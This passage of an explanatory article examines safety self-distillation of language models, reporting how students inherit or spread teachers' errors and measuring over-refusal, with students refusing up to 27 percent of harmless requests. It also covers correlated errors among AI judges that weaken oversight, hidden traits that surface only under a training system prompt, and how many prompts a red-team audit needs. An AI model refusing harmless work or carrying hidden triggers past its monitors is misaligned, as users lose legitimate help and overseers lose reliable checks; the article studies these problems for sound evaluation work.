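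This doesn't show that the student avoids its teacher's errors. Out of 100 harmful requests, the smaller teacher would get 19 wrong and its student 9. The student may have kept 9 of the teacher's errors and corrected the other 10, or it may have corrected all 19 and made 9 new ones. The first seems more likely, since a well-disguised harmful request probably gets past both models, but only comparing their answers to each request would settle it.

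A higher safety score could also come from a stronger habit of refusing. Liu and colleagues propose that the student learns the teacher's shift towards refusing but not its hesitation. That would remove unsafe answers but could also make needless refusals more common. Both students refused more harmless requests than the untrained models did. Testing the teachers on the same requests would show whether the students also refused more than their teachers. Li and colleagues' SafeSteer students refused far fewer harmless requests than their teacher, but they had trained only on harmful requests.

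Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the teacher with the current student every 100 steps, this time training on all tokens. Qwen3-1.7B then handled 91.6 percent of harmful requests safely, up from 83.5 percent with a frozen teacher. Its average score on mathematics, science and programming fell from 60.5 to 55.4 percent. The results for this run don't include a measure of needless refusals, so we can't tell how much of the extra safety came from refusing more requests of all kinds.

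### What information each safeguard adds

A model can't reliably correct its own consistent errors, so the other safeguards all bring in some information from outside. What they can catch depends on that information:

| Safeguard | Outside information | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by type of request | Which requests are harmful | Harmful answers among the targets | Needless refusals |
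| Filtering with an answer key | Correct answers | Wrong final answers | Bad reasoning behind right answers |
| Separate reward model | The judgments it learned from | Faults it learned to score | Other faults, and errors it shares with the teacher |
| Human labels on a sample | People's judgments | Errors that all the models share | Rare errors and those people overlook |
| Benign prompts | Which requests are harmless | Refusals that spread during training | Refusals of requests unlike those prompts |
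| Different teacher | Another model's answers | Errors peculiar to the original model | Errors that both models make |

*RS-OPSD* (2026), a method for answering questions about remote-sensing images, checks the teacher against the known correct answer and discards its guidance when the teacher is wrong. Refusals rarely have a known correct answer, so developers often use a safety judge instead. When *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* repeated ThinkSafe, the judge Llama-Guard removed unsafe answers from the training targets. The five students still refused between 7.6 and 27.0 percent of harmless requests in one test, compared with at most 0.5 percent before this training.

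**Reward models and judges.** Even a judge trained on more than safety, unlike Llama 2's reward model, may share the teacher's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for judges that choose the better of two answers. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then $n$ judges provide about as much evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

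independent ones. Ten judges built from five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4. Any of these three is a better judge than the open-weight models, but agreement between them adds little. Changing the type of judge may not help much either, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and specialised decision models.

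**Human labels.** Human labels, like an answer key, can catch an error that all the models make. People can also judge responses that have no answer key, such as refusals. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. Developers can also train on human labels, as the CIFAR-10 researchers did by including true labels in every batch.

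**Benign prompts.** An ordinary benign anchor preserves the teacher's needless refusals along with its good answers. OPSA uses the label "harmless" to tell the teacher not to refuse, which should correct some of those refusals. But its students still refused between 7.6 and 20.8 percent of harmless requests in the test used for ThinkSafe, so correcting the teacher doesn't stop refusals from spreading.

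Using a different teacher can replace unnecessary refusals with harmful answers. The OPSA experiments included students that learned from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These students refused at most 3.0 percent of the same harmless requests, but they gave harmful answers in 34 to 51 percent of cases on average, compared with 2 to 32 percent for OPSA students. Qwen3-8B became less safe with the DeepSeek teacher than it was before training.

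A second model helps most when its errors differ from the original model's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more similar between accurate models and between models with the same developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. But Tan and colleagues had some success using a second model to help detect errors. For errors that Qwen2.5-7B made every time, a detector trained on Qwen's internal activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding activations from Llama-3.1-70B raised this to 0.879, and using a small Llama model instead still raised it to 0.845. The detector also needed examples with outside labels.

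### An audit before and after training

A developer can find more of the teacher's errors by starting before training, while the model still contradicts itself:

1. Run the model several times on each prompt in the source and target contexts. Keep the responses and the original weights.
2. Have people label every disagreement between the contexts and a random sample of the agreements.
3. Train the student, along with a control student whose teacher gets no added information.
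4. Test both students on new prompts and in contexts that the training didn't include. Compare their responses with the original model's, prompt by prompt.

Each prompt needs several runs because a failure that occurs one time in 20 has about a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once in ten runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that testing with few samples per prompt substantially underestimates the risk of failure.

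The sample of agreements matters because the model may be wrong in both contexts. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, the responses in the two contexts disagreed on 260 and agreed on 740, including 70 where both were wrong. Labelling the disagreements would reveal 30 of the teacher's errors. If the developer also labelled a fifth of the agreements, or 148, they would find about 14 errors, which suggests about 70 among all 740. The sample is small, so the 95 percent range is roughly 40 to 100. Labelling only the disagreements would give no estimate of the errors made in both contexts.

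The control student shows whether the teacher's added information caused a change. In one of Qiu and Agarwal's comparisons, students whose teachers saw only the problem did better than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 percentage points for the 4B model and 8.6 for the 8B model. The gain seems to have come from letting the teacher use a reasoning mode that the student lacked, but without the control, the researchers could easily have attributed it to the solution.

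The final tests should cover harmless look-alikes, new disguises and different system prompts, including none, because a hidden trait may show up only with the system prompt used in training. Africa and Mani also recommend searching for failures again after consistency training. The developer can use the saved responses to tell whether each error is inherited, has spread or is new.

### How many prompts the audit needs

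If a flaw appears on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A tester needs 299 prompts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a flaw at least once if it occurs 1 percent of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a flaw with a rate of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000. With StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, a tester would miss the rarer flaw 73.1 percent of the time.

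If a test of $n$ prompts finds no failures, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$, or 1 percent for 300 prompts. This assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If it misses a fifth of them, the developer needs 373 prompts to have the same chance of detecting a 1 percent failure rate.

Measuring a change in how often a flaw appears takes many more prompts than seeing the flaw once. The developer would need about 2,300 independent prompts before training and another 2,300 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 percent at the usual significance level. Using the same prompts both times can reduce this number.

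All these figures overstate what the tests show if the prompts are related. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 requests, each disguised in ten ways, and the flaw depends only on the underlying request. All ten versions of a request pass or fail together, so the developer has only 30 independent tests. The chance of seeing a flaw that affects 1 percent of requests drops from 95 to 26 percent.

Usually the versions are only partly alike. If each request has $m$ versions whose results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured failure rate grows by a factor of

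$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

the same expression that reduced ten judges to 3.5. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same school mathematics problem. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. At that correlation, 300 prompts made from 30 requests would measure a failure rate about as precisely as 39 independent prompts.

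Qiu found a much lower correlation, typically about 0.04, for programming tasks from the same code repository. At that value, the 300 prompts would be as informative as about 220 independent ones. Disguised requests may not behave like either case, but a developer can estimate their correlation from a pilot test or from earlier models' results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for related questions. These make the reported uncertainty more accurate, but they don't make up for a lack of variety in the questions. Qiu found that a similar correction still understated the uncertainty when the problems came from only ten templates. With a fixed budget, it is usually better to test more requests than more disguised versions of the same ones. To find a flaw that appears only with a specific trigger, an audit also needs prompts that contain that trigger.
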